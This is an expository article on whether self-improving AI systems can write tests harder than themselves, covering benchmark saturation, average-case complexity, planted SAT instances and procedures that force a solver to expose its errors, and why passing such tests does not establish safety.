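# Can Learning Systems Write Tests Harder Than Themselves, and Can Such Tests Certify Safe Self-Improvement?

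## What it means for a test to be harder than its author

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, training data or parameters and keeps the changes that make it better at some task. To decide which changes to keep, it needs a test, which is a set of programming tasks, mathematics problems, opponents or simulated worlds, and a way of scoring the results. People have written most of these tests, but the tests become less informative as the systems improve, and new ones take experts a long time to write, so researchers have tried to get the systems to write their own. It isn't obvious that this can work, because a system that can't solve a problem seems badly placed to set it and mark the answers. Even if it does work, a system that passes its own tests may be more skilled but no safer to leave running. Cryptographers and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem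 takes, have worked on problems related to both questions since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have more recently run experiments on them.

### Why fixed tests run out

The simplest self-improvement loop proposes a change, runs the old and new versions on the test, keeps whichever scores higher, and repeats. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the coding version, in which an agent edits its own code and keeps the edit if more tests pass. Such a loop can only choose between versions that the test distinguishes. Once every candidate passes nearly everything, the remaining differences in score are mostly noise, so the choice is mostly random. The same researchers built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to try to avoid this problem by replacing the evaluator as the agents improve. They report that their own long searches stalled when they kept the evaluation fixed.

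The same happens to public benchmarks, where it is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models score near the highest level anyone has observed and their scores no longer differ reliably. It measures this with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, how far chance alone would move it). The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On a test of 400 questions, if the best model scores 94% and the fifth best scores 90%, the index is about 0.80. If the fifth best had scored 80%, it would be about 0.16.

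By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined had high saturation (0.7 or more). I trust the ranking more than the count.

The standard error is calculated as if a test of n questions had √n questions, so 400 questions count as 20. Using all 400 lowers the index in the first example from 0.80 to about 0.01. When the researchers used the full count, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band.

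Age made only a modest difference. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% already counted as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Fully machine-made benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also young, so it is too early to attribute this to how they were made.

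These figures don't measure how quickly a given test becomes too easy. Iacob and colleagues say this happens "within months", and it did with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred research-level problems by expert mathematicians. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best AI score on FrontierMath at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The test's maintainers corrected it in June, so the two scores probably come from different versions, and some of the rise may be due to the corrections.

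A total score also doesn't show which questions still distinguish between candidates. Easy questions are the first to stop doing so, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, because a question that every candidate answers correctly adds the same point to every score. Test makers can respond with harder questions. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of task AI models can complete, added much longer tasks to its suite in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure".

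### What a useful test needs

When a system writes tests, there are three roles. The generator writes the tests, which are meant to challenge the solver. The verifier decides whether an answer is right, and may be a program, a proof checker, another model or a person. One model can play more than one role.

A useful test must be hard for the solver, have a right answer, and let the verifier recognise that answer. Each condition is easy to meet alone. No solver can find a whole number that is both even and odd, because none exists. Whether people will still read a certain novel in 2200 is a hard question with a right answer, but nobody can check the answer today.

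Multiplying primes gives a small example that meets all three requirements. The author chooses the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them to get 8,633, and asks for the prime factors. This takes one multiplication, and the author knows the answer even if it can't factor anything. A solver that tries each prime in turn finds 89 on its 24th division. The question has exactly one right answer, since every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way, and anyone can check it by multiplying.

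A valid test is hard for a given solver if that solver can't solve it within the time limit. Factoring 8,633, for example, is easy for a solver that looks for a difference of two squares. Because the author chose two primes that are close together, 89 and 97, that solver finds 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) on its first try.

FrontierMath is a full-scale test with the same parts. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, software scores it, and the attempt ends after a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The requirement that proved difficult to meet was having the right answer. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, although experts had written and vetted them all. A generator with less mathematical skill than those experts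 is likely to make such errors too, and a faulty question can easily be mistaken for a hard one because good solvers fail it.

A test's author need not know the answers in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so their answers could be graded even though nobody had an answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best model scored 3% and the others scored 0%.

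### Quick to check, slow to find

Complexity theory has exact terms for this difference between finding an answer and checking one. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications, or 90,000 for two 300-digit numbers. Factoring a number by trying divisors one by one is not polynomial, and would take roughly 10³⁰⁰ divisions for the product of two 300-digit primes. Better methods need far fewer steps, but much of modern encryption has rested on the belief that none is fast enough to factor such numbers in practice.

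P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, 89 is a witness for "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?"

The standard example of an NP problem is SAT, which asks whether some setting of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Setting both A and B to true satisfies the formula "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (A or not B)", and that setting is the witness. If we add "and (not A or not B)", no setting works. We can show this by listing all four settings, but with 100 variables the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, so a "no" may be much harder to demonstrate than a "yes".

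All problems in NP translate into SAT in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for them all. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such algorithm exists. That belief concerns the worst inputs, so many large SAT formulas can still be easy, and in fact many are. A generator still has to find ones that its solver fails to solve.

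A verifier is sound if it never accepts something bad and complete if it never rejects something good. The same terms apply to a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to a system. A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. As an example of incompleteness, Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A verifier with a wrong answer key is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

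Many tests give a program a world to act in instead of a question to answer. The terms for these tests come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program is the agent, and the world it acts in, such as a maze, is the environment. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action from what it observes, and the reward is a number that scores the results. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. When a generator builds mazes, the agent is the solver, and a check for reaching the exit is the verifier. A maze without an exit is like a question without an answer. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, links the recent gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics to software's ability to check solutions in those fields.

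### Where a generator gets its advantage

If the generator and the solver are copies of one model, with the same time and the same information, the generator needs some advantage to set a problem that the solver fails. That advantage can come from four sources.

A problem may be easier to build than to solve because the generator can start from the answer. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding those two factors given only 8,633.

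The generator may have more time than the solver. It can spend a day searching for the answer to a puzzle and then give the solver a minute. The puzzle needs no special construction, but the generator's advantage shrinks when the solver gets more time.

A test generator may be able to inspect the solver, by reading its code or by watching where it fails. If a factoring program never tries divisors above 80, a generator that can read the program can pick 8,633, which is 89 × 97, even if it is no better at factoring. Tests made this way can be very hard for one solver and trivial for another.

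Or the generator may have outside help from human experts, measurements of the physical world, or a proof checker. Adamczewski and Bloom drew on a published collection of open problems and the proof checker Lean. When a generator has such help, some of the credit for the test belongs to the source of the help, which matters if the claim is that a system improved by itself.

None of these makes a test worth passing. A test that asked a solver to factor ever larger products of primes could keep getting harder indefinitely, and its answers would be quick to check. A rising score would show progress at factoring but give little evidence of progress at programming. Newsroom America reports second-hand that METR met the broader problem when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

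### Improvement and safety

Comparing the scores of a system's old and new versions can show whether it has improved. If the old version solves 600 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 650, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck becomes a more likely explanation if the self-improvement loop tried a hundred versions and kept the best. The comparison can be valid even if the tasks are an imperfect sample and the new version fails 350 of them.

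Safety is the absence of serious failures, including on inputs that nobody tried. Suppose the new version does something disastrous, such as deleting a user's files, on 0.3% of tasks. At a million tasks a day, that is 3,000 disasters daily. Yet it would have about a 5% chance of getting through a 1,000-task test without one, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A clean run on that test therefore rules out failure rates much above 0.3%, at 95% confidence, but doesn't rule out lower ones.

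Even that bound assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones the system will meet in use. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them at random, and a change to the system can create failures that the old tests don't cover. Harder tests help with this only if they are hard in ways that expose such failures. A system may solve every difficult programming problem a generator can write and still delete the files. A mathematical proof about a program can cover all its inputs, including untested ones, but only for the property that someone managed to state precisely.

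## Mathematical results on generating hard problems with known answers

Whoever wrote the factoring question about 8,633 started from the answer. Theorists have studied more generally whether an efficient program can keep producing problems that efficient solvers fail to solve, and whether it can also produce the answers. Assuming that P and NP differ isn't enough to settle either question, because the formulas on which a fast SAT algorithm fails might be so rare that no efficient generator would ever produce one.

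### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

In this theory, the problems come from a samplable distribution. Any randomised program defines such a distribution if it takes a length n and outputs a problem of that length in polynomial time. The program may output some problems more often than others.

A problem is easy on average for such a distribution if some algorithm always solves it correctly and rarely takes long. Leonid Levin, who founded the theory, made "rarely" exact by requiring that, for some fixed ε > 0, the average of T^ε grow no faster than n, where T is the number of steps. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* shows why Levin did not simply require a polynomial average running time. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on almost every input and 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ. Its average is only about n + 1 steps, but if a later stage takes the square of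 that time, the average jumps above 2ⁿ. A problem is hard on average if, for some samplable distribution, no algorithm meets Levin's requirement.

Levin's definition also implies that if a problem is easy on average, a test-writer can gain at most a polynomial advantage over a solver. The share of inputs of length n that take the solver more than t steps is at most Cn/t^ε, for some constants C and ε > 0. With C = 1, ε = ½ and n = 100, at most one input in 10,000 takes more than 10¹² steps, so someone drawing inputs at random should expect to draw at least 10,000 before finding one. The bound shrinks as t grows, so harder inputs take longer to find.

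### Five possible worlds

According to a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. Impagliazzo calls the teacher Professor Grouse and imagines that he wants revenge, so he looks for problems that Gauss can't solve in front of the class. Grouse has to present an answer afterwards, so he can only use problems whose answers are quick to check. His chances of success depend on which of five possible worlds he lives in. When Impagliazzo described these worlds in 1995, no one could rule out any of them.

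Three of the worlds differ in whether one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a small chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate.

| World | What holds there | Can Grouse produce hard problems efficiently? | Can he produce them with answers? |
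|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | No | No |
| Heuristica | NP has hard problems in the worst case, but all are easy on average | No | No |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Yes | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |

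In Algorithmica, any procedure that Grouse uses to check an answer gives Gauss a fast way to find one.

Hard problems exist in Heuristica, but finding them is hard too. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that he can't solve in a month. But Impagliazzo points out that the difficulty could build up, because in Heuristica the time to solve a problem may depend on the time someone spent thinking it up. If solving takes twice as long as posing, and each solution suggests the next problem, then a problem that took an hour to pose takes two hours to solve. The next one has three hours of work behind it and takes six to solve, and the one after that has nine behind it and takes 18. The tenth takes about four and a half years. A system that built each new test on its last solution could follow the same path, although posing each problem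 would take half as long as solving it.

Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but Grouse can't solve them either. A program that writes solved problems turns random coin tosses into a problem and its answer. Without one-way functions, Gauss can work backwards from the problem to some coin tosses that would have produced it, then run Grouse's program on them to get an answer.

In Minicrypt, Grouse can set a problem that he can answer and Gauss can't. He picks a random x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function, and asks Gauss for any input that gives y. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can also agree on a problem by talking aloud in class. Both know the answer, but Gauss can't find it even though he heard the whole conversation. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to our world because the public-key encryption of the time appeared secure.

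Nobody has proved which world we live in or ruled out Heuristica. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best progress on a related question about the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that extends NP to questions such as whether a circuit has a smaller equivalent. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve every problem in it in time 2^O(n/log n), even in the worst case. Equivalently, if any problem in the hierarchy needs more time than that, some problem in it is hard on average. This time bound is still far above polynomial, and Goldberg and colleagues proved that a large family of standard proof techniques can't lower it to polynomial.

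### Generators that keep the answer

Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990), in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, had already defined the kind of program that Grouse wants. In their game, the generator receives a length n and outputs a problem x of that length with a witness w. The adversary, any polynomial-time program, sees only x and wins if it finds any valid witness, even one different from w, or if the generator outputs nothing. A generator is α-invulnerable if, for every adversary, there are infinitely many lengths at which the adversary wins with probability at most 1 − α. A 0.9-invulnerable generator therefore beats any given adversary at least 90% of the time at those lengths.

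Invulnerable generators are closely related to one-way functions. Given a one-way function g, a generator can pick a random w and output the problem "find an input that gives g(w)". Conversely, it must be hard to recover an invulnerable generator's coin tosses from the problem it outputs, since otherwise Gauss's method from Pessiland would solve the problem.

The main result, a completeness theorem, is that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then SAT has one too. For example, if factoring turns out to be easy but some obscure puzzle is hard, a single SAT generator written without knowledge of that puzzle would still produce hard formulas. The SAT generator uses a list of all generator programs. The length of the requested formula determines which program it runs, and it translates that program's output into a formula. Since the program may produce hard problems only at some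 lengths, the SAT generator picks the length of the program's problem at random from 2ᵐ possibilities, where m is the program's position on the list. If the first good program is number 100, the chance of running it at a particular hard length is about 1 in 10³⁰. The theorem still holds because this chance is a constant, but it is so small that the generator is useless in practice.

Abadi and colleagues recover the lost hardness by filtering. The generator runs a known adversary on each problem it makes, discards those the adversary solves, and tries again. One round of filtering raises the level of invulnerability from α to at least 2α/(1 + α). Starting from 10%, seven rounds bring it above 93%. The generator can do this without being better than the solvers at solving problems, as long as it produces a reasonable share of problems that they fail, with the answers attached.

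It is also an open question whether P ≠ NP alone guarantees that invulnerable generators exist. The same researchers showed that a proof of this guarantee could not rely only on arguments that still work when every program can consult the same arbitrary outside source of answers. Many familiar arguments in complexity theory are of that kind.

### How a planted answer leaks

Building a problem around its answer doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard. The standard example is 3-SAT, in which a formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each containing three literals (variables or their negations). Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where they change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Using them as tests is difficult because many solvers can find solutions but can't show that there are none. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, by Achlioptas,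 Jia and Moore, explains that when such a solver fails, it may be unclear whether the formula had no solution or the solver missed it. A solver that can show there are none can settle the question, but only for formulas small enough for it to handle.

A test-writer can avoid the ambiguity by planting a solution. The simplest method picks a secret setting of the variables and adds random clauses, rejecting any that the secret setting violates. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, and the secret setting satisfies seven. Each variable appears in the form that matches its secret value in four of those seven, and in the opposite form in three. Abadi and colleagues show that a solver can therefore guess a variable's value by counting which form appears more often. The majority is wrong roughly one time in ten if the variable appears 70 times, and less than once in 10,000 if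 it appears 700 times. With n variables, a constant multiple of n ln n clauses is enough to recover the whole secret setting with high probability.

They give a second example, subset sum, in which the solver has to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The person setting the puzzle can easily plant an answer by picking some of the numbers and announcing their sum. If the numbers come from a large enough range, an algorithm by Lagarias and Odlyzko solves almost every such puzzle. Early designs for public-key encryption had relied on subset sum being hard.

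One repair for 3-SAT is to require that the secret setting make at least one literal true and at least one false in every clause. The opposite setting then also solves the formula, so counting single literals reveals nothing. Abadi and colleagues showed that counting pairs of variables breaks this rule once a formula with n variables has around n² ln n clauses. Most tests contain far fewer. For example, a formula with 200 variables and 5.5 clauses per variable has 1,100 clauses, while n² ln n is over 200,000. Achlioptas and colleagues tested the rule on shorter formulas and found them about as hard as random ones with no planted solution.

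But Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, report that WalkSAT solves these formulas in polynomial time. WalkSAT starts from a random setting and flips one variable at a time, and once a few variables lean towards one of the two solutions, their neighbours tend to follow. The new repair keeps a single planted solution and changes how often each kind of clause appears. A clause with t true literals gets a weight of qᵗ, where q is less than 1, so the more thoroughly the secret setting satisfies a clause, the rarer that clause is. The share of literals that agree with the secret setting works out as

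(1 + q)² / (3 + 3q + q²).

At q = 1 this fraction is 4/7, the original leak. It equals one half when q² + q = 1, which gives q ≈ 0.618. Below that value most literals disagree with the answer, and Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive. At q = 0.3, about 42% of literals agree with the answer.

They tried three solvers. zChaff, which guesses values and backtracks when it meets a contradiction, found the balanced formulas (q ≈ 0.618) about as hard as random ones without a planted solution, and the simple planted ones far easier. Survey Propagation, which passes numerical messages between clauses and variables, solved simple planted formulas with 10,000 variables up to 5.6 clauses per variable, and formulas with two opposite solutions up to 4.8. It failed on balanced formulas at 4.25, the same density at which it fails on unplanted ones, even though every balanced formula has a solution.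 WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially on the balanced formulas and faster still on the deceptive ones. It failed to solve some deceptive formulas with only 200 variables after 10⁸ steps.

Deception works only above a certain density of clauses. Below it, a deceptive formula also has solutions far from the planted one, and its misleading literals lead the solver to them. Deception also depends on the solver not knowing how the formulas were generated. At q = 0.3, a solver could get most variables right by giving each one the value favored by the minority of its literals, so these formulas are partly tailored to particular solvers' methods. The balanced formulas don't have this weakness. The evidence for both kinds is experimental, with at most 600 variables in the WalkSAT runs, and Jia and colleagues left a proof of exponential difficulty to future work.

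### Hard tests and representative tests

An invulnerable generator's hard problems needn't resemble the ones a solver will meet in use. Watanabe proposed a stricter framework in 1994, which *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) describes and extends. It concerns NP search problems, in which the solver must find a witness rather than answer yes or no. For each length n, the generator outputs either a solved problem or nothing. It must output each solvable problem with probability at least 1/q(n) times that problem's natural frequency among solvable problems of that length, where q is a polynomial. If an algorithm fails on a fraction ε of the solvable problems of some length, testing it on a polynomial-size sample from such a generator will expose an error with probability at least ε.

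Watanabe proved that some NP search problems have no such generator unless the complexity classes RE and NE are equal. NE, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that an algorithm can check within 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c. RE contains those that a randomised algorithm can decide within such a limit, if it never says "yes" wrongly and says "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. If the two classes were equal, randomised algorithms could decide every problem in NE within such a limit, which Karg and colleagues consider unlikely.

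The proof uses problems that have only one question of each length. If that question has a witness, it is the only solvable question of its length, so its natural frequency is 1. The generator must therefore output it, with a witness, at least once every q(n) runs on average. Running the generator a small multiple of q(n) times could then find the witness, which would give every problem of this type a fast randomised algorithm. This is possible only if RE = NE.

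Karg and colleagues add that a generator may not exist even when the answers are trivial. In their example, the right answer to every solvable question is "1", but they choose a distribution in which the solvable questions are themselves the witnesses to some other hard problem. Producing a solvable question therefore requires finding a witness.

They also consider generators that may output unsolvable problems, as long as they label every problem correctly. Factoring has such a generator, but SAT almost certainly doesn't, at least if the generator has to cover all formulas of a given length about equally. The coin tosses that led such a generator to label a formula unsolvable would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, and few theorists expect all unsolvable formulas to have short proofs. So although the completeness theorem makes SAT as good a source of hard solved problems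 as any in NP, those problems will probably be a skewed sample of SAT.

### Hardness assumptions can change

All practical generators of hard problems with known answers rely on unproved assumptions. Impagliazzo observed in 1995 that people believed factoring was hard only because two decades of research had found no good method, and that a quantum computer could in theory factor numbers efficiently. Cryptographers have since begun replacing factoring with problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of these lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient.

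In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time for certain structured lattices grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. This growth is far slower than cryptographers had assumed. As a rough illustration, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies 2ⁿ by 2¹⁰²⁴ but multiplies n^(log₂ n) by only about two million. A test-writer who increased n to make problems harder would therefore gain much less than expected against a solver with a quantum computer.

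The encryption in use is safe from this attack for now. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that standard schemes fix n at 256, 512 or 1,024, which is much too small for the new algorithm to help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of two of the standards. Anthropic found no faster attack on lattices that lack the extra structure.

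A month earlier, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a similar assumption about SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI reached a similar result independently. Neither result made the balanced or deceptive formulas easier to solve in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

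### Problem sizes and learned skills

The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas a real test has a fixed size and a time limit. An invulnerable generator defeats each adversary at infinitely many lengths, but Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may know which lengths those are, or whether any is small enough to use. Researchers still have to measure the difficulty of a particular test by running actual solvers on it, as Jia and colleagues did. The theorems also apply only to formal problems with a fixed rule for checking witnesses, and many skills people want from a learning system have no such rule.

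Problems from an invulnerable generator are also a poor measure of a learner's progress. Anyone who has the generator's program can produce as many solved examples as they like, but a solver that first trains on a polynomial number of them is still a polynomial-time adversary. It therefore fails at infinitely many lengths, where its score would stay low after any polynomial amount of practice. This property is useful in cryptography, but a self-improving system needs problems that it fails now and could solve after learning something, and invulnerability gives no way to generate those.

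## Mathematical results on making a solver expose its own errors

An invulnerable generator has to defeat every efficient solver without seeing any of them. A self-improving system has an easier task, because it only needs to defeat its current solver, whose code it can read. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved that, given the code of any efficient algorithm that fails to solve SAT, a procedure can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong. The procedure uses the faulty algorithm to find these formulas, so it doesn't need a better SAT solver.

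### Contradictory answers

The solver in the theorem takes a formula and outputs only yes or no. Gutfreund and colleagues first build a search version, which also has to produce values for the variables that make the formula true. It runs the solver on the whole formula and stops if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it sets the first variable to true and then to false, and runs the solver on the two simpler formulas that result. It keeps one that gets a yes and repeats the step with the next variable. Once every variable has a value, it checks whether those values make the original formula true.

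Suppose the formula is "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (A or not B)". Setting A to true leaves "B", and setting A to false leaves "B and not B". If the solver answers yes to the full formula and no to both simpler ones, at least one of the three answers is wrong, because a formula has a solution exactly when at least one of its two simplifications does. Here the wrong answer is the no to "B". If we add "and (not A or not B)" to the formula, both simplifications become "B and not B". If the solver gives the same three answers, the wrong one is now the yes to the full formula. The search version can't distinguish these two cases and doesn't need to, because it reports all three formulas either way.

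A solver can also answer yes at every step and still lead the search to variable values that don't satisfy the formula. Its last yes was then to a formula that has no variables left and is false, and the search version reports that single formula.

So the search version has three possible results: a solution that it has checked, the solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" for the original formula, or a short list of formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong. It never returns a false solution. If P ≠ NP, it must miss solutions at infinitely many formula lengths, because otherwise SAT could be solved in polynomial time.

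### A formula about the solver's failures

A solver that always answers no never contradicts itself, so checking for contradictions won't expose it. To catch such a solver, the procedure also constructs a formula about the solver.

Gutfreund and colleagues use the statement "there is a solvable formula of length n for which the search version finds no solution". The broader statement "there is a formula of length n that the solver gets wrong" is less suitable because the solver's only errors might be yes answers to formulas without solutions, and such errors may have no short witness. A witness for the narrower statement is the missed formula together with one of its solutions, and anyone can check it by running the search version. The narrower statement therefore belongs to NP and translates into a SAT formula, Φₙ. The translation has to describe the solver's computation step by step, so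 the procedure needs the solver's code and the solver has to be efficient.

Now take a length n at which the search version does miss a solvable formula, so that Φₙ has a solution. The procedure runs the search version on Φₙ, with three possible outcomes:

1. The search runs into a contradiction. The procedure outputs the formulas involved, and the solver got one of them wrong.
2. The solver answers no to Φₙ. That answer is wrong, so the procedure outputs Φₙ.
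3. The search finds a solution to Φₙ, which spells out a solvable formula x that the search version misses. The procedure then runs the search version on x. This run can't find a solution, so it either ends in a contradiction or stops because the solver wrongly answers no to x. Either way, the procedure has its error.

The solver that always answers no falls under the second case, since it misses every solvable formula and Φₙ describes exactly that failure.

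### How often the solver errs

A generator can turn the three formulas into a test by picking one at random. The formulas may have two different lengths, so a generator that must output formulas of exactly length n combines two runs of the procedure and picks from up to six formulas. A deterministic solver then errs with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths. For randomised solvers, Gutfreund and colleagues proved an error rate of 3%, which they did not try to optimise.

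Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma’s paper*, calculates that the earlier paper's method gives an error rate of almost 1/6 for randomised solvers if the formulas may be longer than n. The rate is this low because the generator has a one-in-three chance of picking the right formula, and the solver may answer that formula wrongly only about half the time. Vereshchagin doubles the rate to almost 1/3 by choosing the formula more carefully. The generator runs the solver many times on each of the three formulas and records the share u of runs that give the more common answer. If u is below two thirds for some formula, the generator outputs that formula, because the solver gives each answer more than a third of the time and so errs at least that often whichever answer is right. Otherwise the generator picks one of the three at random, weighting each by 1/(2u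 − 1).

For example, suppose the shares are 70%, 100% and 100%. The weights are then 2.5, 1 and 1, so the generator prints the first formula 56% of the time and each of the others 22% of the time. If only the first majority answer is wrong, the solver errs with probability 0.56 × 0.7, or about 39%. The probability is also about 39% if only the second or only the third is wrong. With equal weights, it would be about 23% if only the first were wrong.

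A solver that tosses a coin for every answer is wrong half the time, so no generator can force an error rate above one half on every solver. Vereshchagin left open whether the error rate a generator can force for SAT can be raised from one third to one half.

### Failures that come with proof

In the second of the three cases above, the procedure outputs Φₙ because the solver answered no to it. That answer is wrong only if Φₙ has a solution, but at some lengths it may not have one, and the procedure can't tell. At Adam Smith's suggestion, Gutfreund and colleagues therefore posed the problem of building a "dreambreaker", which outputs both a formula that the solver misses and a solution to it. One-way functions would make this easy, but the goal was a dreambreaker that relies only on NP being hard in the worst case.

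Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) built one in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*. They consider solvers that search for a solution and check it, so the only possible error is to miss a solution. They also change Φₙ to cover a range of lengths, so that it states that the solver misses some solvable formula of length between n^(1/k) and n, for a suitable constant k.

If the solver finds solutions to Φₙ for infinitely many n, each solution contains a missed formula and that formula's solution, so this case is settled. The difficult case is a solver that solves no Φₙ beyond some length. Bogdanov and colleagues noticed that each solvable Φₙ is then a formula that the solver misses, so it can serve as the missed formula needed to solve a larger Φ.

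Suppose Φₙ has length n² and k = 3. The generator first solves Φ₁₀ by trying every possible solution, which gives it a formula of at most 10 symbols that the solver misses. Φ₁₀ is 100 symbols long and the solver can't solve it, so Φ₁₀ and its solution form a solution to Φ₁₀₀. Φ₁₀₀ is 10,000 symbols long, and in the same way, it and its solution form a solution to Φ₁₀,₀₀₀. The generator thus gets long formulas that the solver misses, along with their solutions, but has to search only for the solution to Φ₁₀. The time for that search depends on the solver but not on the length of the final formula. It could still be enormous, because nothing limits how large the first failure is.

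The same researchers used the dreambreaker to build a "quasi-hard sampler", a single generator that works against all solvers with a given time limit. For each i from 1 to n, the sampler combines the first i programs on a list of all programs into one solver, which runs each program for the permitted time and returns any solution found. The sampler then runs the dreambreaker on this combined solver. A formula that defeats the combined solver defeats all i programs in it. The sampler outputs the last formula that defeats its combined solver, along with the formula's solution.

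Professor Grouse could use such a sampler to embarrass Gauss even in a world without one-way functions. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Grouse would only need to spend longer preparing the problem than Gauss spends trying to solve it. Gauss could still check the answer quickly.

### What the guarantees cost

All the results below hold for infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily for every length.

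| Result | Assumption | Output | Solvers it defeats | Generator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutfreund and colleagues, three formulas | The solver fails on SAT | Up to three formulas, one of them an error | One, given its code | Polynomial, but longer than the solver's |
| Vereshchagin | No efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT | A formula that the solver gets wrong almost a third of the time | One, given its code | Polynomial, but longer than the solver's |
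| Bogdanov and colleagues, dreambreaker | P ≠ NP, or its randomised counterpart | A missed formula and its solution | One, given its code | Polynomial, but longer than the solver's |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, quasi-hard sampler | No efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT | A missed formula and its solution | All with a given polynomial time limit | Polynomial, but longer than that limit |
| Gutfreund and colleagues, fixed distribution | No efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT | A formula that is sometimes an error | All efficient ones | Slightly more than polynomial |

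The first result needs no assumption about P and NP, because if P = NP, the generator could run a correct fast solver and look for a disagreement. The assumption P ≠ NP matters because it guarantees that every efficient solver fails. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) points out that nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic relative of it, VP ≠ VNP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Such a proof would remove the assumption from the basic dreambreaker, but it need not reveal at which lengths the dreambreaker works.

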